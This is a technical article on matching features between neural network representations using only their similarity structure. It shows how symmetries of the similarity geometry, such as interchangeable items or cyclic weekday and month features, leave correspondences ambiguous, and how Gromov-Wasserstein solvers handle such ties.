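# Symmetries of representational geometry and the ambiguity of feature correspondences

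## Matching features by their similarities

Feature matching is the attempt to find, for each part of one neural network's internal representation, the corresponding part in another network, a person or an animal. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, treat the comparison of such systems as a problem shared by cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. One way to find the correspondence uses only the similarities among items within each system. If both systems have the same pattern of similarities, one can try to lay one pattern over the other and see which items match. But a pattern may fit over its copy in more than one way, as a square still fits its outline after a quarter turn.

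### Representations, features and similarity matrices

A representation is a function that assigns a vector, a list of numbers, to every input of a system. For a network, the numbers are usually the activations of one layer. A feature is a unit of that representation that one could try to match: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or an element of a dictionary learned from the activations. Researchers compare all of these. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) collects findings that include "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same pattern in a range of vision models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses directions, giving each word the vector that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026)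 splits the object similarities of 162 vision models into a small set of learned dimensions and estimates how often each one reappears across models.

An item can be a feature, a concept, a stimulus such as a photograph, or anything else whose similarities one can list. A similarity matrix D has one row and one column per item, and its entry D<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity or distance between items i and j.

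Take five animals and a language model that has learned about them from text. The distances below are invented.

| Text model | fox | owl | rabbit | mouse | vole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| owl | 4 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| rabbit | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| mouse | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| vole | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A vision model has learned about the same animals from photographs, but nobody has kept the names.

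| Vision model | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| R | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| S | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| T | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The distances identify three of the five animals. The distance 8 occurs once in each system, between owl and rabbit and between Q and T. The distance 4 also occurs once in each, between fox and owl and between S and Q. Owl and Q appear in both pairs, so Q is the owl, S the fox and T the rabbit. P and R must be the mouse and the vole, but the distances can't determine which is which, because mouse and vole have the same distances to every other animal. Either choice makes the two tables agree perfectly, so finding the true matching requires a fact from outside the tables, such as what the photographs show.

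In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) make the optimistic case that each concept has a signature, a distinctive set of relations to the other concepts, which recurs in text, images and sound because all three come from the same world. They note that concepts have no such signatures when there are only two of them or when all are equally similar.

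### Two tasks under one name

The animal example is a case of unpaired matching, where the task is to match items between two systems that share no labelled examples. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that finding the map from one representation to the other is a regression problem when the data are paired, but that without pairs a single vector has no absolute meaning and only the relative distances and the distribution of the points can be used.

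In the other task, both networks process the same thousand photographs, so the photographs are already matched and the unknown is which neuron or direction in the first network corresponds to which in the second. This task provides more information, because each feature has a list of a thousand activations and one can correlate these lists directly across networks. A researcher who keeps only the similarities between photographs loses this information. If X has one row per photograph and one column per feature, the matrix of inner products between photographs is XXᵀ, which doesn't change when a rotation mixes the columns. Two networks can therefore have identical similarities between photographs but quite different neurons.

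Unpaired matching is the subject of *Exact symmetries and the number of tied matchings*, *What Gromov-Wasserstein matching does with a tie*, *Near-symmetries and noise*, *Matching experiments without labels* and *Breaking ties with known pairs*, and it comes up again in *Colour inversion and whether tied matchings differ*. Feature matching on shared stimuli comes up in *Rotations leave feature directions open* and in the sections on sparsity and causal role.

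### The matching problem as a formula

Let D and D′ be the distance matrices of two systems with n items each. A matching is a permutation π that sends item i of the first system to item π(i) of the second. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, use the standard score, the summed squared difference between D and the relabelled D′:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2,\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\mathcal{L}(\pi)$$

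The best matching is the one with the lowest score. In the animal example, the true matching and the one that swaps mouse and vole both score 0, while the one that swaps fox and owl scores 44. Other criteria differ in detail. Roads and Love, for instance, maximise the rank correlation between the entries of the two matrices.

This is a quadratic assignment problem, because each term depends on both where i goes and where j goes. If P is the table with P<sub>ik</sub> = 1 when i goes to k and 0 otherwise, expanding the square leaves two constants and the term −2 Σ D<sub>ij</sub>D′<sub>kl</sub>P<sub>ik</sub>P<sub>jl</sub>, which is quadratic in P. If the mismatch between each i and each k were known separately, the problem would be linear and fast algorithms would solve it. Unpaired data don't provide these separate values, because how well "fox" fits S depends on how everything else is matched.

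Two sets of n items can be matched in n! ways, which is 120 for five items, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 2.7 × 10³² for thirty. Finding the best matching is NP-hard in general, and Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, report that even commercial solvers fail on some instances with fewer than thirty items. This difficulty is separate from the ambiguity. A better solver may find a matching with a lower score, but it cannot determine whether mouse or vole is the right match when both choices score 0.

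A small change to the example breaks the tie. Suppose both models place the vole at distance 6 from the owl instead of 7. Now only the true matching scores 0, and swapping mouse and vole scores 4. But if two entries in the second table were each off by one unit (owl–mouse recorded as 6 and owl–vole as 7), the wrong matching would score 0 instead. This is a near-symmetry, and near-symmetries may matter more in practice than exact ones.

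### Why anyone expects this to work

Matching features by their similarities relies on well-trained models converging on similar geometry. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different media, approach one shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that a bias towards simple solutions narrows the options further. They also analyse an ideal case in which a contrastive learner is trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. The similarities it learns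 equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would by chance. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, these frequencies are the same in both media, and so are the similarity matrices.

Real models fall well short of that. Huh and colleagues measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model overlapped with those in a language model, using 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

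Later papers have questioned how much models agree, and on what. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but little fine structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide and deep networks get inflated similarity scores even on unrelated data, and corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled pairings. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a global similarity measure fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. You, Jang and colleagues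 (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models also agree on which items are related at the global scale, but that this agreement also weakens as the test demands closer agreement on distance. Some of the similarity may not come from learning, since untrained language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) scored 0.864 on a global measure, while trained ones scored 0.612.

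The hypothesis also has defenders, and some of the evidence for it has improved. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attributed part of the drop in Gröger and colleagues' global measure to how the correction handles a maximum over layers, and argued that global convergence remains an open question. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the link between alignment and language ability in newer models by using detailed captions. With these captions, neighbour overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same medium. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved that certain networks, trained separately on paired observations of the same scenes, learn the same representation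 up to one rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) replies that the theorem does not apply to the accompanying experiments.

So some convergence is real, but its extent is disputed, and the evidence is weakest for distances, which the matching formula uses. Even if D and D′ agree, so that the true matching scores well, a wrong matching that preserves the geometry could also score well. The alignment studies don't rule this out, because they start from known pairs, and the shuffled pairings in Gröger and colleagues' correction are random and so unlikely to preserve the geometry. Convergence may even make the problem worse. As Syrota and colleagues point out, common contrastive objectives push representations towards an even spread over a sphere, and an evenly covered sphere looks the same after every rotation.

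### The argument

An automorphism of a similarity matrix is a relabelling of its items that leaves every entry unchanged, such as swapping mouse and vole in the first version of the example.

1. The only evidence about the correspondence is the similarities within each system.
2. A criterion built on these similarities alone gives the same score to matchings that differ by an automorphism.
3. Real feature geometries have exact symmetries, or near-symmetries within the noise.
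4. So the criterion does not single out one matching.

Premise 1 is true of unpaired matching by definition. For features on shared stimuli, it holds only if the researcher discards everything except the similarities. *Reality and Practice* observes that the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis is purely relational, since it compares representations only through the similarities they induce. Real systems provide evidence beyond similarities, and the three sections on breaking ties examine how much known pairs, sparsity and causal role can help.

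Premise 2 has a short proof. Let τ be an automorphism of D′. Then D′<sub>τ(π(i))τ(π(j))</sub> = D′<sub>π(i)π(j)</sub> for every i and j, so π and τ∘π produce the same relabelled matrix. Any criterion that uses only D and that matrix must therefore give both matchings the same score, whether it sums squares or ranks correlations. Xu and Kanan prove the corresponding result for automorphisms of D and stress that it holds for any sample size or optimiser. *Exact symmetries and the number of tied matchings* counts the ties, and *What Gromov-Wasserstein matching does with a tie* extends the point to soft matchings.

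Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3. Symmetry is easy to find in sets that experimenters build to be regular. For example, nine evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel map onto themselves after any rotation by a whole number of steps. But in a natural set of 200 everyday objects, placed by human similarity judgements, Xu and Kanan found no large relabelling that came close to preserving the similarities. They don't claim that alignment is at risk in general. Syrota and colleagues prove that exact symmetry is the exception for data spread smoothly over a surface, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove it and, once it is gone, no sufficiently small change can restore it. This is a good reply to the first half of the premise but doesn't answer the second, because an asymmetry smaller than the measurement error doesn't help in choosing a matching. *Near-symmetries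 and noise* covers how large the asymmetry must be, and *Rotations leave feature directions open* covers a symmetry of the criterion rather than of the data.

Under an exact symmetry, several matchings tie for best and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one. Under a near-symmetry, there is usually a single best matching, but it may be best only because of noise (see *Matching experiments without labels* for how often this happens in practice). For example, in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) coarsely aligned vision and language models without any pairs, but did not recover the exact item-by-item correspondence. Whether choosing the wrong one of two tied matchings is a mistake about anything real is a separate, philosophical question (see *Colour inversion and whether tied matchings differ*).

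## Exact symmetries and the number of tied matchings

In the animal example, swapping mouse and vole changed none of the distances, and two matchings tied with a score of 0. One can count such ties from a single matrix, without running a matching algorithm, because their number equals the number of automorphisms of that matrix.

### Automorphisms, groups and orbits

In symbols, a permutation σ of the items of D is an automorphism if D<sub>σ(i)σ(j)</sub> = D<sub>ij</sub> for every i and j. The permutation that leaves every item in place is always an automorphism. Performing two automorphisms in a row gives another automorphism, and so does undoing one. A set of operations with these properties is called a group, and Aut(D) is the group of all automorphisms of D. For the first version of the animal table, Aut(D) has two members, "change nothing" and "swap mouse and vole".

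The orbit of an item is the set of items that automorphisms can send it to. Fox, owl and rabbit each have an orbit to themselves, while mouse and vole share one. An item's match is ambiguous if its orbit contains more than one item, and the number of tied matchings is the size of Aut(D). This size equals the size of any item's orbit multiplied by the number of automorphisms that leave that item in place. For the mouse this gives 2 × 1 = 2, and for the fox 1 × 2 = 2.

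### Counting the perfect matchings

Suppose D′ is simply D with its items renamed, and let π\* be the true matching, so that D′<sub>π\*(i)π\*(j)</sub> = D<sub>ij</sub> for every pair. Take any automorphism σ of D and apply it before π\*. The resulting matching is also perfect:

$$D'_{\pi^*(\sigma(i))\,\pi^*(\sigma(j))}=D_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}=D_{ij}$$

Every perfect matching has the form π\*∘σ for some automorphism σ of D. To see this, let π be any perfect matching, and let σ be the permutation that applies π and then undoes π\*. Then D<sub>σ(i)σ(j)</sub> = D′<sub>π(i)π(j)</sub> = D<sub>ij</sub>, so σ is an automorphism and π = π\*∘σ. Different automorphisms give different matchings, so the number of perfect matchings equals the size of Aut(D).

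A researcher who has only the two matrices and picks a perfect matching at random therefore finds the true one with probability 1/|Aut(D)|. The probability that a single item is matched correctly can be much higher, since it is one divided by the size of the item's orbit. Adding these probabilities over all items gives the average number of correctly matched items, which equals the number of orbits. In the animal example, the average is four out of five, because fox, owl and rabbit are always matched correctly, and mouse and vole are both matched correctly half the time.

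### Imperfect copies

Real systems are never exact copies, but the ties don't depend on a perfect fit. Let π be any matching, good or bad, and σ an automorphism of D. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi\circ\sigma)=\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}-D'_{\pi(\sigma(i))\,\pi(\sigma(j))}\right)^2=\mathcal{L}(\pi)$$

The first step replaces D<sub>ij</sub> by the equal entry D<sub>σ(i)σ(j)</sub>, and the second holds because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. The previous section proved the same for automorphisms of D′. So if either matrix has an exact symmetry, every matching, including the best one, ties with others.

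Noise in only one of the two systems therefore does not break the tie. Suppose the vision model places P at distance 6 from Q instead of 7, and the text table is unchanged. The vision table now has no symmetry, since P and R differ. But matching the mouse with either P or R still scores 2, and no matching scores lower. The tie remains because nothing in the text table corresponds to the difference between P and R.

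This matters when a researcher compares a network with an idealised structure, such as a calendar, a colour wheel or a taxonomy. If the reference is a calendar with seven evenly spaced days, its symmetries produce ties even if the network's weekdays are unevenly spaced. Breaking a tie requires a difference in both matrices, and the true matching then scores lower only if the two differences agree.

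### Four worked counts

| Structure | Items | Tied perfect matchings | Orbits (average number of items matched correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items all at the same distance from each other | 5 | 5! = 120 | 1 |
| Items evenly spaced on a ring | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Leaves of an evenly branching binary hierarchy | 8 | 2⁷ = 128 | 1 |
| The animal table, with one interchangeable pair | 5 | 2 | 4 |

With five equidistant items, every permutation preserves the distances, so the similarities contain no information about the match.

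On the ring, Monday can go to any of seven places. Tuesday must then go to one of the two places next to Monday's new place, and this choice fixes the other five days. That gives 7 × 2 = 14 automorphisms: seven rotations and seven reflections that reverse the order of the week. They form the dihedral group of a regular heptagon.

The hierarchy splits a group of eight items in half, then splits each half again, down to single leaves. The distance between two leaves depends only on the level at which their branches separate. There are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 branching points, and exchanging the two branches at any of them preserves all distances. The seven choices are independent, so there are 2⁷ automorphisms. Half of them exchange the two main branches, so if those were birds and mammals, a randomly chosen perfect matching would have an even chance of mapping every bird to a mammal.

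There can be many tied matchings even when few items are in doubt. For example, a thousand items that include ten separate interchangeable pairs and no other symmetry have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 perfect matchings, but only 20 items are in doubt, and a randomly chosen perfect matching gets 990 items right on average. The weekday ring has only 14 perfect matchings, but a randomly chosen one gets just one day in seven right on average.

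### Looking alike locally

Items in the same orbit have the same list of distances to the other items, because an automorphism only rearranges the list. The converse is false, because all the items in a set can have the same list of distances even when the set has no symmetry other than the identity.

The Frucht graph, which Robert Frucht described in 1949, is a standard example. It has twelve nodes and eighteen links, and every node has three neighbours. In a matrix with 1 for a link and 0 for no link, every row therefore contains three 1s and nine 0s. Yet the graph's only automorphism leaves every node in place.

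The triangles in the graph explain why. Nine of the nodes form three separate triangles, and the other three, x, y and z, belong to none. An automorphism sends triangles to triangles, so it can only permute x, y and z among themselves. Node x is linked to both y and z, which aren't linked to each other, so x must stay fixed. The third link of x leads to a triangle that y is also linked to and z isn't, so y and z must stay fixed too. Following the links outwards from x, y and z shows in the same way that the remaining nine nodes are fixed.

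A method that compares items only by their number of neighbours could not distinguish the twelve nodes, although the full matrix identifies each one uniquely. So when a simple matching method fails, the cause may be the method rather than a symmetry.

### Is exact symmetry rare?

The main objection to the argument is that exact symmetry hardly ever occurs outside textbook examples. A classical theorem about random graphs, proved by E. M. Wright in 1971, supports this objection. If each pair of n nodes is linked independently with probability p, then as n grows, the graph almost certainly has only the trivial automorphism when p lies between slightly more than (log n)/n and slightly less than 1 − (log n)/n. For a thousand nodes, that range is roughly 0.7% to 99.3%. Béla Bollobás later gave a more combinatorial proof.

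A rough calculation shows why. Two nodes are interchangeable only if they have the same links to all the others. In a graph with 30 nodes and p = ½, a given pair does with probability 1 in 2²⁸. There are 435 pairs, so the expected number of interchangeable pairs is about 0.0000016. Permutations that move more nodes are more numerous, but each must preserve many more links. Below the lower limit, the theorem fails because some nodes have no links, and any two of those are interchangeable.

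The theorem applies directly to matching. In *Improved Achievability and Converse Bounds for Erdős-Rényi Graph Matching*, Cullina and Kiyavash (2016) studied two random graphs on the same nodes whose links are correlated, as when the same people use two social networks. Someone removes the names from one graph, and the task is to restore all of them. Their upper and lower bounds for exact recovery differed by a factor of two. In *Exact alignment recovery for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs*, Cullina and Kiyavash (2017) closed this gap for sparse graphs with enough correlation. Exact recovery is possible if the probability that a pair has a link in both graphs is slightly above (log n)/n, and impossible if it is slightly below. When the two graphs are identical, this is Wright's threshold.

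Cullina and Kiyavash's proof of the impossible case uses the automorphisms of the graph made up of the links that both graphs share. Each automorphism gives a matching that fits at least as well as the true one. No method can therefore succeed with probability greater than one divided by the number of these automorphisms, and for sparse shared graphs that number grows without limit. Two graphs can be impossible to match even when neither has a symmetry of its own (see *Near-symmetries and noise*).

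The objection is even stronger for measured distances. If the entries of D are real numbers with some random variation, two of them are almost never exactly equal. This fits the result of Syrota and colleagues that a tiny change in a smooth distribution can remove its symmetry.

But the theorem is about random graphs, and real structures are not random. *On Automorphism Groups of Networks* (2007) found that many real-world networks, unlike classical random graphs, are richly symmetric. *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (2018) describes a typical network as a large core of nodes that no automorphism moves, plus many small groups whose nodes can trade places. In one example, ten small permutations combine into 18,432 automorphisms. In most of these networks, though, a link is either present or absent, and the 2018 paper cautions that this assumption may not be realistic when links have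 weights from observation or experiment. Similarities between learned features are weights of that kind, so one has to look at the features themselves.

### Cyclic features in language models

Days of the week and months of the year are the best-studied candidates. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the geometry of the months to how often pairs of months occur near each other in text, which depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove that if this frequency depends only on the interval, a word-embedding model, which learns a vector for each word from such co-occurrences, places the months along sine and cosine waves that together form a loop. They found the predicted shape both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

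The interval between two months stays the same when all months shift by the same amount or when the year runs backwards. If the pattern were exact, the twelve months would have 12 × 2 = 24 automorphisms, and their mutual similarities would not be enough to identify January.

The pattern is only approximate. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other groups, starting from a condition on co-occurrence statistics that has the same form as the definition of an automorphism. They tested how well real data satisfy this condition. In 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text, replacing the value for each pair of months with the average for its interval reproduced 87% of the variation. Only the remaining 13% could distinguish one month from another, and some of it may be sampling noise. The result was similar for the 24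 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, where a fully symmetric version of the co-occurrence matrix reproduced 82% of the variation. The relevant group contains transposition, which moves a chord up or down the scale, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. Together these can send any chord to any other, so an exactly symmetric matrix would leave all 24 chords in a single orbit.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day of the week over many sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. The seven averages lay around a ring in calendar order. In Llama, neighbouring days were between 44.33 and 59.81 degrees apart, where even spacing would give 51.43. They also found that the days behave like seven separate states and that the arcs between them appear to encode nothing, so it is reasonable to treat the days as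 seven items.

The weekday ring therefore has no perfect symmetry when the exact angles are used. But suppose a researcher keeps only which days are close, linking two days if they are less than 60 degrees apart. This links all neighbouring days but not days two steps apart, which are separated by at least 88 degrees. The result is a perfect seven-node ring with all 14 automorphisms, built from real activations. Discarding small differences can turn a near-symmetry into an exact one. Gröger and colleagues found more convergence on neighbours than on distances, which is a good reason to discard these differences. The information that two models share most reliably may therefore also be more symmetric than the exact angles.

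A symmetry of the seven weekdays may not extend to a larger set of words. If the set also contains "church" and "payday", an automorphism that rotates the week can leave these words fixed only if each is equally far from every day. Otherwise it must move them too. Karkada and colleagues found that the loop of months survives even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because many other words vary with the season. Those words help to produce the loop, but a word such as "snow" could also show which part of it is winter. Matching a whole vocabulary is therefore less ambiguous than matching the months alone.

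The second caveat is that a model can use items differently even when their arrangement is symmetric. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August with the same base-10 addition it uses for numbers, rather than by simply rotating the circle. It then converts the sum back to a month in its late layers. The similarity matrix doesn't contain this kind of evidence (see *Breaking ties with causal role*).

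### Opposed pairs and near-duplicates

The other candidates come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined dictionary elements that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Many form pairs whose members point in nearly opposite directions. On a scale where 1 means an exactly opposite partner, most elements active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

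Whether such a pair produces a tie depends on the rest of the dictionary. Swapping the two elements of a pair, w and −w, changes the similarity with a third element x from w·x to −w·x, and these are equal only if x is perpendicular to w. If the dictionary consisted of k mutually perpendicular opposed pairs, swapping the elements within any of the pairs and reordering the pairs would give 2<sup>k</sup> × k! automorphisms, or 48 for three pairs. Real dictionaries have more elements than dimensions, so their elements can't all be perpendicular, and swapping a single pair is at best a near-symmetry.

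Opposed pairs also depend on how the researcher builds the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that a dictionary whose elements can only have positive activations needs two elements for a quantity that is often positive and often negative, and that the pairs disappear when activations can have either sign. The ambiguity remains, because reversing both an element's direction and the sign of its activation doesn't change the sum.

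Interpreting the two sides may not resolve the ambiguity either. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries with two-sided elements. In its blinded audit, judges could rarely identify opposite meanings for the two sides, although interventions on them did have opposite effects.

The simplest candidates are near-duplicates, like mouse and vole. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicate elements with several training methods. One variant of the paper's own method left 3,191 duplicates in a dictionary of 12,288 elements for the language model Pythia-160M, and adding a penalty on similar elements reduced this to zero. Swapping two elements whose cosine similarity is 0.97 changes their similarity with any third element by at most about 0.24. The typical change is about 0.009 when the third element is an unrelated direction in a space of 768 dimensions.

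Near-duplicates are much more common in some dictionaries than in others. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) measured how similar each element is to its nearest neighbour in dictionaries for language and vision models, and found some differences between the dictionaries. Sun and colleagues saw no near-identical pairs among the frequently active elements they studied. Michaud and colleagues also describe how cyclic structure could enter a dictionary. When they trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, the elements spread out around it, and dozens could share one circle before the benefit of adding more levelled off. The effect disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and it is unclear which case is closer to real activations.

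The objection is right about exact symmetry in measured similarities, which none of these features has been shown to have. But language models contain nearly symmetric features, which a random graph would not, and a researcher can make the symmetry exact by rounding the similarities, keeping only neighbours or using an idealised reference. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how large the remaining asymmetry is relative to the noise.

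### How extra constraints reduce the ties

Suppose a researcher knows something beyond D, such as how often each feature is active, which features affect which others, or where one particular item belongs. Call this information E, and require a matching to respect E as well as the similarities. By the same proof as before, the perfect matchings are now the true one combined with each automorphism of D that also preserves E:

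$$\mathrm{Aut}(D,E)=\{\sigma\in\mathrm{Aut}(D):\ \sigma\ \text{preserves}\ E\}$$

This set is a subgroup of Aut(D). The match is unique only when the subgroup is trivial, meaning that it contains just the permutation that leaves every item in place.

On the weekday ring, knowing which of two neighbouring days comes first rules out the seven reflections and leaves the seven rotations. Knowing only where Monday belongs leaves two matchings, the correct one and the one that runs the week backwards from Monday. Knowing both facts leaves only the correct matching.

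The size of a subgroup always divides the size of the whole group, so a constraint that removes any ties removes at least half of them. But a constraint can also remove none. If all seven weekdays were equally frequent in text, their frequencies would be the same after every rotation and reflection, and all 14 matchings would still tie. Extra evidence, however much there is, removes ties only if it differs between items in the same orbit.

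## What Gromov-Wasserstein matching does with a tie

Many researchers look for a correspondence using soft matchings, which can split an item among several partners. Splitting does not resolve the tie. For example, matching the mouse half to P and half to R scores worse than either of the two tied matchings it combines.

### Couplings and the distance

Each item has a weight, and the weights in each system add up to 1. If nothing else is known about n items, each gets weight 1/n. A coupling is a table T whose entry T<sub>ik</sub> is the weight moved from item i of the first system to item k of the second. No entry is negative, row i adds up to the weight of item i, and column k adds up to the weight of item k. A one-to-one matching of equally weighted items is a coupling with a single non-zero entry in each row and column.

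Facundo Mémoli used couplings to define a distance between whole structures, in a 2011 paper on object matching. Researchers have since applied it to shapes, single-cell data, word embeddings and human colour judgements (see *Colour inversion and whether tied matchings differ*). With squared differences, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is

$$\mathrm{GW}(D,D')=\Big(\min_{T}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl}\Big)^{1/2}$$

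The first factor in the sum is the squared difference between the distance from i to j and the distance from k to l. The sum averages this factor over two matched pairs, (i, k) and (j, l), drawn independently with probabilities T<sub>ik</sub> and T<sub>jl</sub>. This average is the cost of the coupling. For a one-to-one matching, it equals the earlier score ℒ(π) divided by n². In the animal example, the matching that swaps fox and owl therefore has a cost of 44/25 = 1.76.

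The distance is zero exactly when some one-to-one map between the two systems preserves all distances and weights. Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026) prove this for finite sets in *Discrete Gromov–Wasserstein Duality* and show that every optimal coupling then comes from such a map. A coupling T that splits item i between k and l can't reach zero, because the sum then contains the term (D<sub>ii</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)²T<sub>ik</sub>T<sub>il</sub>. This term is positive, since D<sub>ii</sub> is zero and D′<sub>kl</sub> is not. The exception is a pair of exact duplicates at distance 0, which can share weight without adding to the sum. The proposition excludes duplicates by requiring that no two items have identical rows.

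With equal weights, the zero-cost couplings are therefore the perfect matchings, one for each automorphism (see *Exact symmetries and the number of tied matchings*). Unequal weights add a constraint, which can reduce their number.

### The smallest tie

Let the first system contain two points, A and B, at distance 1, and the second contain X and Y, also at distance 1. Each point has weight ½. Let s be the share of A's weight that goes to X. X and Y must each receive weight ½, so the same share of B's weight goes to Y. The rest of A's weight goes to Y, and the rest of B's goes to X.

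For two randomly drawn pairs, the distance between their first members differs from the distance between their second members only when one pair is straight (A–X or B–Y) and the other is crossed (A–Y or B–X). For example, A–X and A–Y give different distances because A is at distance 0 from itself while X and Y are at distance 1. A drawn pair is straight with probability s, so the cost is 2s(1 − s).

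| Coupling | Share s | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (A to X, B to Y) | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly straight | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Even blend | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swap (A to Y, B to X) | 0 | 0 |

The average of the two optimal couplings is the worst possible coupling. The two optimal couplings are isolated from each other, since every path between them passes through higher values of the Gromov-Wasserstein objective.

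The same happens on the weekday ring. The average of its 14 perfect matchings sends each day equally to all seven places, so it contains no information about the match. If the distance between two days is the fewest steps between them around the ring, the Gromov-Wasserstein objective for this average is about 2.12. In the animal example, blending mouse and vole gives only 0.08, because the two are close together and hold two fifths of the weight. A low objective value therefore doesn't show that a solver has told near-duplicates apart.

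Blending causes another problem when a researcher turns the coupling into a map between two spaces. One common method, barycentric projection, sends each item to the weighted average of its partners' positions. In *Uncovering Challenges of Solving the Continuous Gromov-Wasserstein Problem* (2023), Aramayo Carrasco, Nekrashevich and colleagues trained a neural network on such averages to extend one solver to new data. Under the even blend, A and B would both land halfway between X and Y, where there is no item. The seven weekdays would all land at the centre of the ring.

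### Which answer a solver returns

The Gromov-Wasserstein objective is not a convex function of the coupling T, so it can have several separate local minima, and solvers usually improve a starting coupling step by step. A standard method, conditional gradient, calculates how fast the objective would change with each entry of T. It then finds the coupling that would minimize the objective if those rates were constant, and moves T towards it.

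In the two-point example, descent leads to the identity if s starts above ½ and to the swap if it starts below. At exactly ½ the slope is zero and all couplings have the same linearized objective value, so the result depends on which one the linear solver happens to return. A researcher who starts from the even blend, a natural neutral choice, may therefore get a one-to-one matching determined by an implementation detail, with no indication that another matching was equally good.

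A researcher can expose the tie by running the solver from many random starts, keeping the runs that reach the lowest objective value and checking whether their couplings differ. If two couplings tie and random starts reach each equally often, the chance that ten successful runs all return the same one is 1 in 512. Finding every tied coupling takes longer. The weekday ring has 14 perfect matchings, and if each is equally likely, seeing them all would take about 46 successful runs on average. It is quicker to find one perfect matching and compose it with the automorphisms of D to get the rest.

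Tied couplings give the same Gromov-Wasserstein distance, so a researcher can detect a tie only by comparing the couplings themselves. In *Gromov–Wasserstein Problem with Cyclic Symmetry* (2025), Takeda and Akagi ran each of their solvers from 50 random starts on five pairs of symmetric point sets and compared the distances reached. Comparing distances can detect runs that got stuck at a poor solution, but not ties.

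Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues warn that a structure with symmetries can have several best maps, which may make solvers unstable. They give the example of Gaussian distributions. A Gaussian with a different spread along each of its d axes is unchanged when any axis is flipped, so it has 2<sup>d</sup> equally good maps onto a copy of itself. They also found that most published tests of solvers for continuous data used source and target samples that were statistically related, sometimes item by item. Performance could drop sharply when the samples were independent, so good results on related samples may overstate how well a solver would do on truly unpaired data.

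### What smoothing does

Many solvers add an entropy penalty, which makes each step faster to compute. The penalty is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i,k}T_{ik}\log\frac{T_{ik}}{a_i b_k}$$

where a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the weights of the items and ε sets the strength of the smoothing. It is zero when every item spreads its weight over all partners in proportion to their weights, and it grows as the coupling becomes sharper. In the two-point example, it favours the even blend.

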